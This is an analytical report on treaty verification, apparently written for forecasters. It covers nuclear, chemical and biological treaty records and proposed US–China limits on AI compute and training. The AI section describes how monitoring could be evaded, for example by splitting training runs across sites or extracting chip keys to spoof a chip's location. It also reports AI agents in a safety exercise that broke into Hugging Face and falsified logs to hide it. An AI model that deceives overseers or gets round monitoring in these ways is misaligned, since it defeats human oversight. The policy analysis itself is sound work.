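The 1.14 per cent is much higher than the 0.8 violations per 1,000 party-years in the table above, probably because the data behind it count a ten-year programme ten times, while the table counts it once. The seven established NPT programmes ran for about 94 years in total, which is 1.1 per cent of 8,600 party-years.

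Matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe, so a hidden difference in how much governments wanted the bomb could explain part of the gap. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such a difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS considers theirs the most credible estimate so far but doubts that anyone can ever isolate the treaty's effect. More importantly for judging verification, Fuhrmann and Lupu compared members with countries that had made no promise at all, so their result combines the effects of the promise, the inspections, the offer of civilian nuclear technology and the pressure from allies.

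Kaplow looked only at NPT members, from 1968 to 2010, and asked whether cheating by some leads others to cheat. He reasons that most governments will give up nuclear weapons only if enough others do the same. He measured the treaty's recent record as the number of violators in a given year minus the number three years earlier. Each extra violator on this measure roughly doubled the odds that a member was pursuing nuclear weapons. The effect was mostly in countries that already had strong reasons to want them. For those countries, a shift from a slightly improving record to a slightly worsening one raised the probability of pursuing them by about 25 percentage points.

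Kaplow tested his result against two objections. Governments could not have reacted to programmes that were still secret, so he repeated the analysis assuming that poorer or more isolated states learned of a programme only after five years. A state may also be responding just to a dangerous neighbour, so he repeated it counting only violations outside the state's own region. The result held both times.

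If he is right, one exposed violation may lead to others, so violations are not independent. In that case, the seven NPT cases contain less information than seven separate decisions would, and the intervals in the tables above are too narrow.

Kaplow estimates that when the share of members under full inspection rose by one percentage point, the odds that a member was pursuing nuclear weapons fell by 30 to 35 per cent. When the share with the small quantities exemption rose by one point, the odds were 36 to 47 per cent higher. But these shares are the same for every member in a given year, so the study compares years with one another, not inspected states with uninspected ones. Much else changed as inspection spread, and the Cold War ended. Kaplow points out that scandals tend to lead to more inspection, which would make its benefits look smaller than they are. That is a fair reply to one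 criticism, but it doesn't separate the effect of inspection from the effects of the other changes. The abstract of the version he published in 2022, on Kaplow's *Research* page, reports the finding about past violations but does not mention inspection.

He also found that the treaty's record affected behaviour only once about a quarter of members had accepted full inspection. This makes sense, because a clean record isn't reassuring if violations would have gone unseen. The finding suggests that the BWC, which has no verification, gets little of the benefit that a verified treaty gets from a good record.

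The broadest evidence comes from Hoffman and colleagues, who in 2022 reviewed 224 studies of treaties in many fields. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* reports that the review found treaties outside trade and finance had often fallen short of their aims, and that including a means of enforcement was the main design choice that could improve them. Enforcement differs from verification, though a government can hardly be punished for a breach that nobody has detected. The review measured whether treaties achieved their aims rather than whether states complied with them. The finding about enforcement fits the gas attacks in Ethiopia and Iran, where other states knew of the violation and did little about it.

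### The strongest systems

Baker divided nuclear agreements into three groups and compared the strongest widely used verification system in each with weaker versions. The strongest systems were IAEA inspection under the Additional Protocol, the American–Russian inspections under the INF Treaty, START I and New START, and the international network that monitors for nuclear tests. None had a known major failure, and they detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. The weaker versions had missed several.

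The record contains few attempted violations that tested a verification system. Even if one system had faced three attempts and caught all three, its true chance of detecting a violation could be as low as 29 per cent, because a system with that chance would still catch all three about 2.5 per cent of the time (0.29 × 0.29 × 0.29 ≈ 0.025). Crediting the American–Russian system with detecting the 9M729 missile also overstates what inspectors achieved, because American intelligence discovered the missile after the inspectors had left.

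Two of the three systems have suffered more from governments suspending them than from missed violations. According to CENJOWS (2026), an Indian military think tank, Russia's suspension of New START in February 2023 left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a working verification system for the first time since 1972. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, so the fact that the IAEA lost track of Iranian enriched uranium in 2025 is not strictly evidence against the protocol. The test-monitoring network faces a more direct challenge, because its data could neither confirm nor rule out the small test that the United States accuses China of conducting in June 2020.

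Baker's finding therefore still holds for violations attempted while a strong system was fully working, though the Chinese case may be an exception. The chance that a party shuts the system down also matters when forecasting how a treaty will fare over 20 years.

### How large could the difference be?

One argument that verification makes a large difference is based on what violators achieved. Seven NPT members pursued nuclear weapons, but CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has produced them while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea, the only one of the seven that eventually succeeded, left the treaty first. By contrast, the Soviet Union built a biological weapons industry while it was a member of the BWC. The BWC and the CWC have equal recorded violation rates, even though only the CWC's members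 face inspection. If inspection makes detection more likely, the BWC must have the higher true rate.

Some evidence suggests that verification makes no difference to violation rates. Libya's shells and Iraq's enrichment plant were at undeclared sites, where inspectors had no more access than they would have had under the BWC. The median lag of nine years for nuclear violations is about the same as for the Soviet biological programme. Washington and Moscow withdrew thousands of tactical nuclear weapons without any verification, because neither wanted to keep them. Governments insist on inspection mainly when they distrust each other. According to the article in The Foreign Service Journal, the United States would ordinarily ask for far less verification from Britain than from North Korea. On this view, the seven NPT violators are evidence of how much some governments wanted the bomb, but provide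 little evidence about the effect of inspection.

Chance alone leaves plenty of room for both arguments. With two established violators each, the BWC's violation rate could be anywhere from one fourteenth of the CWC's to 14 times as high. The known biases help to narrow this range:

| Assumption | BWC violation rate as a multiple of the CWC's |
|---|---|
| Detection equally likely under both | 1 |
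| Detection twice as likely under the CWC | 2 |
| Detection four times as likely under the CWC | 4 |
| Detection twice as likely, and North Korea had joined the CWC and kept its weapons | 1.4 |

The true violation rate for unverified treaties is plausibly between one and six times the rate for verified ones, though this range is a judgment, not a statistical interval. Few people would argue for a multiple much below one, since it is hard to see why inspection would increase cheating. Fuhrmann and Lupu's result suggests a rough ceiling of six, because inspection alone should have no more effect than the promise, inspection and outside pressure had together.

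A sixfold difference, the top of the range, looks unlikely. If 2 per cent of the CWC's members have violated it, six times that rate would mean that 12 per cent of the BWC's members, or about 23, have done the same. That would be nearly as many secret programmes since 1975 as UNIDIR counts for the whole past century, open ones included. Twice the CWC rate would mean about eight members, six more than the two established cases, which is easier to believe. A large number of hidden violators is even less likely for nuclear weapons. Baker points out that governments want the bomb partly for deterrence and prestige, and so have good reason to reveal it once they succeed. A biological arsenal brings neither benefit, because its owner must deny having it.

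On these numbers, states do not usually break unverified treaties. Even if outsiders detected only 15 per cent of violators, the BWC's true violation rate would be about 7 per cent of members. The best-supported claim about inspection is that it makes a large forbidden programme harder to build and keep, but the record does not show that it stops determined governments from cheating. For small programmes, such as a laboratory making poisons for assassins, the known cases show no clear difference between verified and unverified treaties.

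## Does exposing violations shorten a treaty's life?

Inspection could make states comply better with a treaty and still make the treaty end sooner. Inspectors can prove that a state cheated, which puts pressure on the other parties to respond, and they may respond by leaving. Governments can more easily ignore suspicions, so a treaty without inspectors might survive a very large breach.

### The INF Treaty and the BWC

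Two treaties at first seem to support this argument. In July 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, which ended five years later. In January 1984, it had formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which is still in force. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023) compared six arms control agreements and found that only the BWC was both in force and working fairly well.

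But American intelligence, not inspectors, exposed the Russian missile, and the accusation came 13 years after INF inspections had ended. The Soviet biological programme also became public, and no party left the BWC when Boris Yeltsin admitted it.

The two treaties differed more in what the United States stood to gain by leaving. The INF Treaty let either party withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The Obama administration accused Russia of violating the treaty but stayed in and tried to bring Russia back into compliance. The Trump administration withdrew, citing the Russian missile, but also wanted to be free to match China's missiles. Leaving the BWC would have freed the United States to make biological weapons, which it had given up before the treaty existed. *The Irreversibility Paradox* points out that Washington had little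 interest in having them again.

The BWC would also have still bound more than 100 other countries if the United States had left, whereas a two-party treaty ends when either party leaves.

### Other endings

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty lasted 18 years after Washington publicly accused Moscow over the Krasnoyarsk radar, ending in June 2002. When President George W. Bush announced the American withdrawal in December 2001, his government said that other states and terrorist groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some states were developing long-range missiles, and that the United States needed defences against them. It did not cite Soviet cheating as a reason.

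The Iran nuclear deal collapsed even though inspection was working. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its enrichment and admit more inspectors in return for sanctions relief. The International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but President Trump withdrew in May 2018. He objected that some limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles, and many of its American critics had wanted no enrichment at all. Trump also cited Iranian files that Israel had recently stolen, but these mainly concerned the weapons programme that inspectors had already described in 2015. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, so its breaches did not cause the American withdrawal. UN sanctions returned in September 2025.

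New START expired on schedule. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia's suspension of the treaty in 2023 made a successor harder to negotiate but did not change the end date.

Exposure did help end the Agreed Framework, the 1994 deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for energy and economic aid from the United States. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States learned of a secret North Korean uranium enrichment programme (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, 2018). As with the INF Treaty, the inspectors had not found the violation.

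| Agreement | Took effect | Violation exposed | Ended | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | 1975 | 1984 | Still in force | – |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | 1984 | 2002 | United States wanted missile defences |
| Agreed Framework | 1994 | 2002 | 2002–03 | Exposed violation |
| INF Treaty | 1988 | 2014 | 2019 | Exposed violation; American concern about China |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016 | None before the American exit | United States left in 2018 | United States wanted stricter terms |
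| New START | 2011 | None established | 2026 | Planned expiry |

Two of the four agreements here with an exposed violation ended largely because of it, and both were bilateral. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Geneva Protocol are still in force despite established violations.

Inspection can also save a treaty by showing that an accusation is wrong. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty went unratified for 16 years. It took effect only after a measurement at the Soviet test site had helped persuade the United States to drop its accusation of cheating.

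### Do unverified agreements last longer?

A University of Denver master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (Budlong, 2021), seems to support the idea that verification shortens a treaty's life. From a dataset of 48 agreements proposed since 1945, Budlong studied the 29 that had entered into force and called an agreement "long" if it lasted more than 24 years. She used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same outcome. The absence of verification was "sufficient" for a long life, meaning roughly that agreements without verification tended to last, though others could last too. Having a body to settle disputes was also sufficient.

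This evidence is weak because of how Budlong coded the agreements. Seventeen of the 29 had no verification, and two of those were voluntary groups of countries that coordinate export controls, which have little in common with a missile treaty. She recorded verification only as present or absent, so satellites alone counted the same as satellites plus inspectors. She also treated an agreement as still in force if another had replaced it, which makes the five-year SALT I freeze "long". The INF and ABM treaties also count as long, because each lasted about 30 years before the United States left.

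Budlong's own cases do not show that verified agreements end early. Eight agreements had verification, a dispute body and at least one nuclear-armed member, and seven of them were long, meaning at least 24 years. Nine had a nuclear-armed member but neither verification nor a dispute body, and six of those were long. The other three had started too recently to reach 24 years. Budlong says her method cannot show that a lack of verification makes agreements last, and she did not measure compliance.

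Most of the verified agreements in her sample were between Washington and Moscow, and such agreements often have short terms. SALT I was to last five years, START I 15 and New START ten, while the BWC and the CWC have no end date. A two-party treaty also ends if either party leaves. If each member of a treaty had a 1 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, a two-party treaty would have a 33 per cent chance of ending within 20 years (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), while a treaty with 189 members would lose about 34 of them and still bind the rest. Comparing the ages of verified and unverified treaties would therefore make verification seem to shorten treaties' lives even if it had no effect.

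### Who does the checking

Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, asks whether agreements on conventional weapons and troops do better when outsiders help to run them. He scored 19 agreements and groups of agreements made since the First World War on nine kinds of delegation, such as whether an outside body had its own staff or could inspect sites. Success was only weakly related to the total score but strongly related to whether third-party states were involved. By his scoring, eight of the nine agreements that involved third-party states were full successes, all but the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine. Of the ten that didn't involve them, one was a full success.

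Agreements that capped the national forces of rival great powers and gave outsiders little or no authority did badly. Lippert scored none of the Washington, London and Anglo-German naval treaties, the INF Treaty or the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe above 0.5 out of 1. When he widened the set to 22 agreements, great-power rivalry was again associated with failure when combined with either national limits or a lack of authority delegated to outsiders. The 1990 settlement that reunified Germany and capped its army had the same features but succeeded.

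These results provide little evidence about whether exposing violations shortens a treaty's life. The INF Treaty and the conventional forces treaty had many inspections, but the parties did the inspecting themselves. The interwar naval treaties had no inspectors and also ended. Some of the successes also covered places where less was at stake, such as the Arctic islands of Svalbard.

He measures success by how long an agreement lasted and whether its parties went to war, not by whether they kept its terms. He scores the 2008 ceasefire in Georgia as a full success, although Russia never pulled its forces back to their pre-war positions as the agreement required.

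### After detection, what?

The American strategist Fred Iklé thought that the debate about arms control paid too much attention to catching cheats and too little to what would happen after they were caught. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection would deter a government only if it expected the consequences to outweigh its gains. The next year he published an article titled "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) re-examines in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*.

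Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response. A "restorative" response puts the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement, for example by building the weapons it had given up. A punitive response leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied. A purely restorative response is a poor deterrent because the cheat risks little. Iklé summed up the cheat's bet as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If a cheat that is caught loses only its gain, the penalty c is zero and the deterrence threshold g/(g + c) is 1, so only certain detection would deter it.

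Withdrawing from a treaty after a violation mainly gives the injured state back the options it had given up. When the INF Treaty ended, the United States could build the missiles the treaty had banned, but Russia could also keep its 9M729 without having to deny the missile's capabilities. The United States achieved more in the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, when it stayed in the ABM Treaty and used Mikhail Gorbachev's interest in START to get the radar demolished.

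Punishing a violation also has drawbacks for the country that does it. Iklé wrote that governments would have to accept higher military spending and more dangerous competition, and he expected many to avoid a confrontation that might harm their other policies. The Treaty of Versailles was an earlier example of this.

From 1920 the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Allied inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Germany. When Britain and France threatened to occupy more German territory in 1920 and 1921, Germany met many of their demands. In December 1924 the inspectors reported that Germany had rebuilt its forbidden General Staff, was training volunteers and still had more weapons than the treaty allowed.

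By then Britain and France wanted better relations with Germany. They signed a security pact with it at Locarno in 1925, left the northern Rhineland in January 1926 and disbanded the inspectorate a year later, with most of the complaints unresolved. In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, described the secret rearmament to parliament, but Koch and colleagues note that his speech had no result. Adolf Hitler renounced the limits in March 1935. The Allies protested, but three months later Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build a fleet up to 35 per cent the size of its own.

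The Allies chose not to act, so the limits stayed formally in force for ten years after the inspectors reported that Germany was breaking them. A treaty's long life can therefore be a sign that nobody is enforcing it.

Koch and colleagues conclude that treaties between two states are generally easier to enforce. Their evidence is thin, because only one of their four cases, Krasnoyarsk, was purely bilateral. But Roberts points out that a violation of a large treaty may threaten only a few members, which is a good reason to expect a weaker response. He observes that East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's violations, and Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's. This may help large treaties survive, because members that don't feel threatened have little reason to punish the violator or to leave.

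### Forecasting survival and compliance

A forecaster needs one estimate of whether a treaty will still be in force and another of whether its parties will be keeping it. Suppose only one party might cheat. Let v be the chance that it does so within ten years, d the chance that others detect the violation, w the chance that an exposed violation ends the treaty, and e the chance that the treaty ends for some other reason, including planned expiry. If e is independent of the rest, the chance that the treaty ends is

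1 − (1 − e)(1 − vdw).

The table uses the cheating and detection rates of the imaginary treaties discussed earlier. Without inspectors, v is 20 per cent and d is 30 per cent, and with them, v is 8 per cent and d is 90 per cent. The table also assumes e is 20 per cent and w is 50 per cent for both treaties.

| Outcome after ten years | Without inspectors | With inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty has ended | 22.4% | 22.9% |
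| In force, with a known violation | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| In force, with a secret violation | 11.2% | 0.6% |
| In force and kept | 64.0% | 73.6% |

The two treaties are almost equally likely to survive, but the one without inspectors is far more likely to survive with a secret violation. Exposure adds little to the chance of collapse here because inspectors also deter some cheating. If they detected violations without deterring any, v would stay at 20 per cent and the inspected treaty's chance of ending would rise to 27.2 per cent. So the argument that inspection shortens treaties is strongest where inspectors detect many violations but deter few.

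For many treaties, e will matter more than anything inspectors find. A forecaster can check the text for a planned end date and ask whether any party wants the weapons the treaty forbids.

States may also keep observing limits after a treaty ends. The SALT I freeze on missile launchers expired in October 1977, but the American and Soviet governments each said they would abide by it while they negotiated SALT II.

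## Which limits on AI computing and training could be verified?

No treaty limits the training of AI models. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed only to discuss AI's risks. Proposals for stricter agreements usually focus on computing power, or compute, because large models need so much of it. Developers train a model by running data through thousands of specialised chips for months and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights. Running a copy of the finished model, called inference, takes far fewer chips.

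An agreement between the two countries might include these five clauses, which run roughly from the easiest to the hardest to check:

1. Each country declares its large data centres.
2. Neither conducts a training run above a compute threshold unless it declares the run.
3. Each carries out safety evaluations of its models as it reports.
4. Each limits the use of AI to automate AI research.
5. Each refrains from specified cyber uses of its models.

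### Six layers of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle reveal violations on its own. The RAND working paper draws on interviews with 18 experts and had not yet been formally peer reviewed. It considers states determined to hide violations and covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

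| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own work for confidential analysis | A government may not trust the chips' maker | No |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | No |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how hard chips worked, and trusted computers re-run samples | Needs computers that both sides trust | No |
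| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Yes |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well | Yes |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings | Yes |

Baker and colleagues expect that a state could probably get around the first three layers until engineers make substantial progress on them. They treat satellite photographs and public information only as supplements.

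The three layers that are usable now depend on people, and an AI project may involve fewer people than a weapons industry. Suppose 2,000 people know about a secret training run. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing it in a given year, the rate used earlier to illustrate defections, the chance of exposure is 0.2 per cent a year. If legal protection and rewards raised each person's chance to one in 10,000, the yearly chance of exposure would be 18 per cent. A whistleblower programme could therefore make exposure much more likely, but only if it reached people whose own government wanted them silent.

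### Declaring data centres

A large AI data centre is hard to hide completely. If each chip and its share of the cooling used 1.5 kilowatts, a centre with 30,000 chips would draw 45 megawatts, and satellites can photograph the substations and cooling equipment this requires. The images don't show which chips are inside or what the chips are doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think secret data centres may be difficult to detect, so they recommend tracking the chips instead. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, which makes it easier to monitor.

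Inspectors could start at once if governments let them in. They would count the chips at each declared site, compare the total with production and sales records, and install cameras to check that no chips leave. This resembles the audit of declared material under nuclear safeguards, and it has the same weakness at undeclared sites.

In time, chips could report their own locations. A server would send a signal to a chip and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal goes there and back within four milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. Using several servers in different places could narrow down the location. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart therefore think chips probably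 need better protection against tampering first.

Sales records will be less useful if China makes more of its own chips. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under American licences, because China was building its own chip industry. In late 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese organisations' rental of advanced chips in overseas data centres. A clause that covered only data centres on each country's own territory would miss such rentals.

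### Capping training runs

The compute in a training run is roughly

number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds.

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run at the threshold would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days. If a country had a million chips and inspectors failed to account for 3 per cent of them, the missing 30,000 would be enough for such a run.

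Scher and Thiergart propose first locating the chips, then ruling out sites that could not support a large training run, and finally checking that the remaining sites are not conducting one. For that check, operators would keep a register of what their chips did, and inspectors would confirm enough of it to show that the unconfirmed chip-days were too few for a violation.

A centre with 30,000 chips provides 3 million chip-days in 100 days. If inspectors confirm 95 per cent of them, 150,000 remain unconfirmed, far too few for a run at the threshold. But 20 such centres would have 3 million unconfirmed chip-days between them, just enough for a run if the centres could work together. The register therefore has to be nearly complete across the whole country.

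Inspectors could check an entry by re-running part of the declared computation and comparing the results. If one in 100 segments of the declared work were false, re-running 100 randomly chosen segments would give a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one false segment, and re-running 300 would give a 95 per cent chance. The inspectors would need computers that both governments trusted not to leak the developer's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Scher and Thiergart also doubt that inspectors could tell from power readings alone what kind of work the chips were doing if a government wanted to disguise it.

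Another approach is to limit how fast chips can exchange data with other chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, one full exchange is about two terabytes, while a page of text is only a few kilobytes. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only very slowly with anything outside the group. The group could still answer users' questions, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access to the chips.

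They also favour the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure processor that attaches to an AI chip and could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. They estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Baker and colleagues still listed the design and manufacture of suitable network taps, a category that includes FlexHEGs, among the unsolved tasks. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research.

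### How the threshold erodes

Even a perfectly enforced compute threshold would become less effective, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years, or about 3,600 chips running for 100 days. A developer could then train it openly without breaking the agreement. The two governments could lower the threshold, but inspectors would then have to watch many smaller data centres, including some that did only ordinary commercial work.

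A developer can also spread one run across several sites. Six centres with 5,000 chips each could together reach the threshold in under 100 days if splitting the work caused no loss of efficiency. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to use a few large centres as long as no agreement forbids large runs, but a ban would give a developer who wanted to cheat a reason to spread the work out. They conclude that inspectors may need to monitor relatively small centres too. If the sites belonged to different companies or were in different countries, inspectors would also have to recognise that separate records described parts of the same run.

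Compute is also used to run trained models, which is called inference. Scher and Thiergart's threshold covers pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, but they accept that later agreements may have to cover further training and inference.

### Checking safety evaluations

Under the third clause, a country would have to show that it had tested the right model and reported the results honestly. The first is easier to show, because a short digital fingerprint calculated from the model's weights changes if anyone alters even one of them. If the model that users reach has the same fingerprint as the tested model, the two are the same.

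The test could take place in a "trusted execution environment", a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. This would hide the weights from the testers and the test from the developer. Nvidia's chips already offer a version of such an environment. Scher and Thiergart expected simple uses of these environments soon, but warned that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government.

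Even a genuine test of an AI model may not reliably show whether the model will do harm. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors could tell a banned SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25 by measuring the neutrons it gave off. No instrument can comparably measure whether a model will do harm. Researchers are studying models' internal workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

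Baker and colleagues concede that even if inspectors could prove that a model scored below an agreed limit on a test of dangerous abilities, someone would still have to show that the limit made the world safer. Inspectors could therefore verify the third clause, in the narrow sense of confirming that the report was true, while the model remained dangerous.

### Automated research and cyber operations

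The fourth clause has at least one prominent supporter, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. According to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, he has proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human involvement. A government would first have to define what it was limiting. If a model designs 100 experiments and a researcher approves them all in an afternoon, it is unclear how much of the research is automated.

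A chip running a model that designs new models may look much like one running a model that writes software for a bank. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to question the company's staff or read records of what people asked the model to do, which are among a company's most sensitive files. Scher and Thiergart consider inference hard to monitor because inspectors must know about every copy of a model. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and then watching that centre closely. The first two clauses would help indirectly, since experiments on large models need compute.

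Developers could also build models that refuse to take part in violations. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

Counting chips helps least with the fifth clause. A hacker may need only a few chips to run a model, far below the scale that Baker and colleagues consider. As with the cyber promises of 2015, most of the evidence would come from victims, and investigators would have to work out who was responsible. With AI, they would also have to establish whether anyone had ordered the attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents then tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, so inspectors would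 be unwise to rely on any record that a capable model could alter.

### When better monitoring reveals too much

Optimists about AI verification emphasise that chips and data centres are physical objects that people can count. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every practical problem they identified. Sceptics emphasise that a model's behaviour produces no signal that outsiders can detect. These arguments mostly concern different treaty clauses. The optimists' argument applies best to clauses on data centres and training runs, and the sceptics' to clauses on evaluations, automated research and cyber operations.

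In a sceptical argument about data centres and training runs in War on the Rocks, Daley considers a US–China agreement much like the second clause. National laws would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep records that show any tampering. A joint secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. The purpose would be to warn each country of what the other was doing, and both could keep developing AI.

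Daley argues that solving one verification problem under such an agreement can make another worse. He starts from Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. The same data centre may train commercial models and do work for an intelligence agency. An inspector checking training runs there could learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work.

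AI tools that detect a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data, so better analysis makes sharing data for verification riskier. For example, a series of brief compliance reports might show how often a laboratory starts new experiments. A rival could also store the reports and examine them years later with better tools. If a government responds by releasing less, its compliance becomes harder to confirm, and opponents of the agreement in the other country can use that doubt to demand more access.

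The effects can cancel out, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, inspectors need an access level of 60 to be confident, but the inspected country can safely allow only 50, so no agreement is possible. Better analysis tools might let inspectors manage with 40, which would be enough for a deal if the country's limit stayed at 50. But if the same tools reveal more secrets at every level of access, that limit might fall to 30, leaving the same 10-point gap as before.

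Daley's suggested remedy is "filterability", which means separating evidence of compliance from other information and letting the inspected country check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The sealed tests and secure processors described above are attempts to do this. Daley calls it conjecture whether they would work against a determined government. The rest of the argument is also untested, because nobody has run such a system. Designers might learn to protect secrets faster than analysts learn to extract them.

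A second difficulty, which is harder to solve through engineering, is that Daley's bargain assumes neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. If the leading country believes being first would give it a lasting advantage, it has little reason to accept any monitoring.

### What nuclear negotiators would advise

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns AI researchers not to confuse the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on civilian nuclear programmes with arms control verification, which rivals design to fit a particular bargain. All five clauses are bargains between rivals, though inspectors checking a data centre would use some of the agency's methods.

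Panda and McKeon advise against planning only for the worst case. Governments find this advice hard to follow when a technology could have terrible consequences, especially when they are uncertain about a rival. A demand to detect every small training run would probably make any AI agreement impossible, so an agreement would need a standard like the American–Soviet one, which tolerated violations too small to matter militarily.

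They also stress the tedious but critical work of defining terms. Negotiators would have to decide what counts as an AI chip, when several short training runs count as one long run, and whether to attribute a data centre to its owner or to the company renting it. Panda and McKeon want technical experts to begin this work before a political opportunity appears, and propose an exchange between verification experts. Baker and colleagues similarly call for pilot programmes. But Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political and expect the same for AI.

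### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Nothing the United States and China had announced about AI by December 2026 provides for verification. They held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel to warn each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, in which they promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" but set out no limits, declarations or inspections.

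Bessent gave more detail about the plans on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

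After Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that the second round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, but whether it did is unconfirmed. In December, Free Press Journal described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear.

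The incident channel could still lead towards the fifth clause. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on which incidents to share. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, has called for mandatory reporting and a shared definition of an AI accident. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most that the current relationship allows.

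## How should a forecaster choose base rates for the clauses of an AI treaty?

To predict whether the United States and China would keep an AI agreement, a forecaster should forecast each clause separately. One treaty could contain all five example clauses, even though satellites would help to check the first and almost nothing could check the fourth. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, inspectors could watch governments destroy declared stocks but had little hope of finding a laboratory that made a few grams of Novichok.

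A single forecast for the whole treaty can also mislead. Suppose three clauses each have a 10 per cent chance of violation and two each have a 30 per cent chance. If violations of the clauses are independent, the chance that at least one clause is violated is 1 − 0.9³ × 0.7², or 64 per cent. That figure gives a reader almost no information about violations involving the data centres.

Some violations of a clause can be easier to detect than others. Suppose inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden training run at a declared data centre and a 30 per cent chance of catching one at a hidden site. A government that knew both figures would use the hidden site, so 30 per cent is a better estimate of the chance of detection than the 60 per cent average. Baker and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to verification generally, because a cheat needs only one way round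 the checks and will pick the safest. They allow an exception when the safest way costs much more, as building a secret data centre might.

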